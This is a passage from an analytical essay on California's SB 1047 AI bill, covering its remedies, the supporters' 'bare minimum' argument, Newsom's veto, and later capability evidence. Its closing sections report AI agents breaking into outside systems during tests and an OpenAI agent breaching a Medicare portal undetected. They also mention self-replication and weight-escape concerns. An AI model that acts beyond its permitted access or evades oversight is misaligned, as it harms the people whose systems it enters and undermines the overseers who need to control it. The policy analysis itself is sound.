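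The enrolled text gave the Attorney General these main remedies:

| Remedy | What could trigger it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty against a developer for breaking its safety duties | A violation that caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety | 10% of the computing cost of training the model; 30% for later violations |
| Civil penalty against the operator of a computing cluster | A violation of the customer-vetting rules, even without harm | $50,000, then $100,000 for later violations; $10 million in total for related ones |
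| Injunction, a court order to act or stop acting | Any violation, even without harm | None stated |
| Damages, including punitive damages | A violation that caused a loss | None stated |

None of these remedies required a critical harm. The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the computing used to train the model, regardless of the amount of damage. If that cost was $100 million, a first penalty could reach $10 million and a later one $30 million. If it was $1 billion, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

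If a developer had neglected the cybersecurity protections the bill required, and thieves had copied its model and used it to take $2 million from bank customers, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of $10 million or more. The harm would have been far from catastrophic, but the cybersecurity duty covered unauthorized access and misuse generally, and the violation would arguably have caused a theft. If the developer had met all its duties and the thieves had succeeded anyway, it would have owed no penalty under the bill.

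Some favorable accounts made the amended bill sound narrower than it was. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, which misstates the level of harm and leaves out injunctions. Calvin more accurately wrote that penalties required actual harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. He also argued that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the Attorney General would have needed a strong case to get one.

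In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Anthropic now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. But it still called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach," and it worried that mandatory audits could bring back some of the early enforcement it had opposed.

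Wiener was right that the bill's liability was narrower than injury law in who could sue and who could be sued. Injured people could already sue developers of any size, while only the Attorney General could bring a civil action for violations of the bill's safety duties. But the bill would have added to existing liability. The enrolled text provided that its enforcement section "does not limit the application of other laws" and that its duties added to those under other laws. After a disaster, a developer could have faced lawsuits from both the victims and the state.

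In some ways the bill also went further than injury law. A negligence claim for damages normally requires an injury, but under the bill the state could have sought a penalty for an imminent threat that had not yet hurt anyone. Andreessen Horowitz noted that contracts between software companies and their users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. SB 1047 voided contract terms that waived liability for violations or shifted it to users in exchange for access to a product. The bill therefore did create new civil liability, as the firm argued, though Wiener was right that most startups would never face it.

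Supporters disagreed about whether the narrower penalties were worth it. Brookings thought the change significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after large harms, but still considered the bill the best light-touch one anyone was likely to get. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. That describes the July 2024 bill better than the enrolled text, which let developers choose their own tests and most of their safeguards.

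## Why supporters called the bill a bare minimum

Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell sent their letter on August 7, 2024, about a week before the main August amendments. They wrote little about the bill's wording. They argued that AI posed a very large danger and that SB 1047 required very little of the companies creating it.

### The professors' argument

Bengio and colleagues feared that people would misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that autonomous agents would increase the danger. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but considered the risks likely enough to require safety testing. They saw "a real possibility" that some would emerge within years rather than decades.

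They also doubted that companies would handle the problem on their own. Developers had made voluntary commitments but had "massive incentives" to do otherwise. Bengio told TIME he worried about companies "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization." In their letter, the professors compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which government and industry had made safe through deliberate effort. They wrote that AI systems that could cause catastrophes faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers."

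They then listed what the bill left out:

- It had no licensing regime.
- Companies did not need a government agency's permission to train or release a model.
- Companies assessed their own risks.
- Companies were not strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning liable however careful they had been.

They therefore concluded that the bill was "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risk, and that striking out its basic measures would be "a historic mistake."

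The list shows that California could have passed something stricter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023, as Wiener reminded Lofgren, although OpenAI later opposed SB 1047. But "bare minimum" implies that anything weaker would have been inadequate, and the list doesn't show that. The professors based that claim on their own judgment of the danger.

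The professors also did not treat the August 7 version as a fixed minimum. They did not abandon the bill when legislators abolished the planned Frontier Model Division and limited civil penalties later that month. In September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, Hinton signed another statement of support, and a group of academics that included Lessig called the bill a "solid step forward."

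The letter also answered investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction. If the risks were imaginary, the professors wrote, companies "should have no issue" with being accountable for reducing them, and if the risks were real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first claim leaves out the cost of compliance, since even a harmless covered model would have needed a protocol, tests and audits. Those costs might be small for a company that had spent $100 million on computing, but they would bring no benefit if there were no danger.

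Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the phrase "bare minimum" in June, before the professors did. They said basic risk assessments and a ban on using models in extreme cases were the least Californians should expect from an industry "claiming to have their best interests at heart." The staff were comparing the bill with the industry's professed good intentions, while the professors compared it with the size of the risk. The staff analysis also called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight."

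### Who would have checked the companies' work

The professors' point about self-assessment needs qualifying, because the bill already included an outside check when they wrote their letter. The committee's June amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before they used or released a covered model. This would have given an outsider some control over release, though it was not government permission. In July the law firm Foley (2024) listed third-party certification among developers' yearly duties.

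The California Legislature's enrolled bill kept the yearly audit but still left the developer to assess whether its model could cause critical harm. An auditor checking compliance could have called the safeguards careless, but did not have to judge separately how dangerous the model was. The bill also required developers to give the Attorney General a yearly assessment of the critical harms their model might cause, and of the risk that following their protocol would not prevent them.

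Bengio made the omission more noticeable a week later in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), a Fortune op-ed that praised the bill for relying on developers' self-assessments. In the next paragraph he wrote, "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework." He meant that legal duties should replace voluntary promises, which is consistent with letting companies run the tests. But he didn't mention the audits, the part of the bill that most directly addressed the problem of companies grading themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had used the same expression in the spring to argue for outside audits, as the Senate Judiciary Committee reported.

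### The case for covering only catastrophes

Bengio was replying to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In her own Fortune op-ed, Li (2024) argued that the bill would discourage open-source development and academic research. She was most alarmed that it set an "arbitrary threshold" based on computing power and cost instead of addressing harms such as bias and deepfakes.

Bengio's op-ed, which Wiener's office helped arrange, focused on open source. He pointed out that the bill's shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled. He also described an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in breach of the developer's terms. Once a developer has released such a model, he wrote, "we can never go back." That is a good reason to think about safeguards before release. But SB 1047 did not count present-day harms like child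 pornography as critical, and Bengio never answered Li's complaint about bias and deepfakes.

Wiener did answer it, in his letter to Lofgren. Congress often combines proposals on a topic into one large package, he explained, but California's legislature considers bills one by one and rarely expects a single bill to solve every part of a problem. More than 50 AI bills had started the session and about 30 were still moving. He listed nine, among them bills on:

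- digital replicas of dead performers and other people;
- sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child pornography;
- deceptive election material;
- watermarks and disclosures for AI-generated content;
- impact assessments for automated decision tools, to address discrimination.

Wiener added that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of these bills too.

This was a fair reply to the charge that California was ignoring present harms. Newsom confirmed in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. But the reply was incomplete, because Lofgren had also named environmental impacts and workforce displacement, and none of the nine bills on Wiener's list dealt with either.

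Gandhi, of the sponsor Encode Justice, conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation and agreed both needed regulation. He called the choice between present and future harms false and asked for a "both/and" approach. Encode Justice was also working on nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and the use of AI in warfare.

There was also a practical reason to treat catastrophes separately. A court can order a company to compensate someone its software unfairly rejected for a job, but it can't undo a pandemic. The June committee analysis quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly make regulation too late. This argument justifies acting before anyone has been hurt, but it doesn't establish how large a potential harm must be for a state to do so.

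The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but thought it too narrow. It told the Senate committee that the $500 million threshold was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted developers to address a model's ability to assist attacks on critical infrastructure, whatever the likely cost. Legislators added mass casualties as an alternative threshold but kept the dollar figure. Supporters could reasonably cite this as evidence that they had settled for less than some safety advocates wanted.

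### Whether the harms were theoretical

Lofgren accused the bill of favoring "hypothetical existential risks" over demonstrable ones, and wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The technology trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" in a joint letter asking for a veto. They noted that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause a mass casualty event.

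They were right about that, but it was weak evidence about the models the bill covered. In June 2024 a RAND researcher had told TIME that no existing system would meet the bill's thresholds, and the safety record of smaller models could not establish what much larger ones might do. The joint letter also cited research finding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were true, it would not address the weapons category, because a terrorist could misuse a model that cannot acquire new skills on its own.

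Supporters had to argue from trends and expert opinion. Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected that models could soon create novel pathogens. He also cited an expert who had tested a model and found its tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. About 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies later signed a statement, reported by Axios, warning that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks."

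Gandhi went further and wrote that AI systems had already given "practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons," but he did not identify anyone who had acquired a weapon that way. The evidence available in 2024 better supported a warning about future harm than a claim about harm already done.

KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* quotes a different complaint from Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, who said the bill regulated hypothetical risks of the technology "rather than concrete risks of actual applications." The joint letter similarly argued for holding people who misuse AI responsible instead of regulating how companies develop it. That approach works for many crimes, but it is less likely to deter someone planning to kill thousands of people, who already faces the heaviest legal penalties and may not expect to survive.

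Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding an "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone" scenario plausible. He was thinking of relatively banal catastrophes, such as hackers or foreign states using AI to take down infrastructure. The bill's text supports his point, since its weapons and cyberattack categories both applied when a person was in charge and the model only helped.

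### How much the case depended on extinction

Wiener wrote to Lofgren that the bill dealt with "very tangible" dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or banking system. He said "Terminator" risks, whatever one thought of them, were "not the focus of this legislation."

The sponsors had sometimes cited the risk of extinction in arguing for the bill. In the spring, the Center for AI Safety's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the statement it had organized in 2023, which called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Bengio and Hinton had signed that statement. The letter also quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the possibility of new models replicating themselves without human help. When the Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the threats had no basis in reality, the committee's staff responded by quoting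 the same line about extinction. The Assembly staff's June analysis described the bill as a response to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction."

So Lofgren did not invent the connection. But by August, supporters were emphasizing other dangers, and the professors' letter did not mention extinction.

The enrolled text mostly supports Wiener's position that existential risk was not the bill's focus. Its findings name weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and $500 million in damage is far short of human extinction. But some provisions fit a fear of losing control of AI. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models and to report a model's unrequested autonomous behavior or the "escape" of its weights if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would be wrong to say that existential risk played no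 part in the bill's design or in a sponsor's reasons for proposing it.

The sponsor's motives matter less to the bill's merits than both sides implied. A legislator who thought the idea of human extinction was absurd could still have voted for SB 1047 to protect the power grid. The motives would be a serious problem only if the more ordinary catastrophes were too unlikely to justify the bill's requirements by themselves.

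### Newsom's veto and Wiener's answer

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He did not accept that the harms were too theoretical to regulate, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Fortune (2024) reported that he proposed a task force led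 by Li to develop new guardrails.

House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) quotes Lofgren welcoming the veto and repeating that any framework should rest on empirical data.

Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor's veto message criticized a bill that "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far." In his office's statement, he called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the text could still change. He added that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

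Newsom's criticisms don't really contradict each other. If training cost is a poor guide to danger, a law based on it can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one. His alternative, which looks at where companies deploy AI, makes sense for hiring software or medical devices. But it would do little about someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen, since no company has deployed the chatbot in a high-risk environment. The model's capability matters more for that kind of misuse than its official purpose.

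### The forecast after two years

The professors predicted that the mistake of stripping out the bill's basic measures would become "even more evident within a year," when more capable systems arrived. The evidence of danger did grow, which is the fair test of their prediction because they were not predicting a catastrophe by August 2025.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, although it had not established that the model could. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions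 came within the professors' one-year period and concerned the first harm on the bill's list.

The evidence on cyberattacks became stronger in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Those organizations were given access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was really better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. By June, Anthropic had launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

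These companies acted responsibly without SB 1047, which weakens the claim that the bill was the minimum needed. But the professors worried about relying on each company to make that choice. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have legally required companies to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

AI agents have also broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the breach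 unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor.

Criminals have used agents deliberately. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports a campaign against more than 1,200 websites, where some successful break-ins cost roughly $50. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters." The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms.

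The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) gives a rough picture of the trend:

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks that AI ran alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

These are counts of published reports, so part of the increase may come from closer attention. Experts also disagree about the consequences. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites specialists who think established security controls can largely contain the threat. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that both boosters and critics of AI expect cyber disruptions to become a routine part of life.

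None of these incidents is known to have reached SB 1047's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The campaign in Beinsure's report probably comes closest to fitting the bill's category for models acting with limited oversight, which did not require an attack on critical infrastructure. But if it breached about 100 companies, losses would have had to average $5 million each to reach $500 million. The tracker's totals count attacks, not deaths or dollars, so some attack or linked series could have cost more than anyone has reported. The tracker lists no model for 170 of its 289 attacks since 2023, so those entries don't show whether the attackers used one large enough for the bill to cover.
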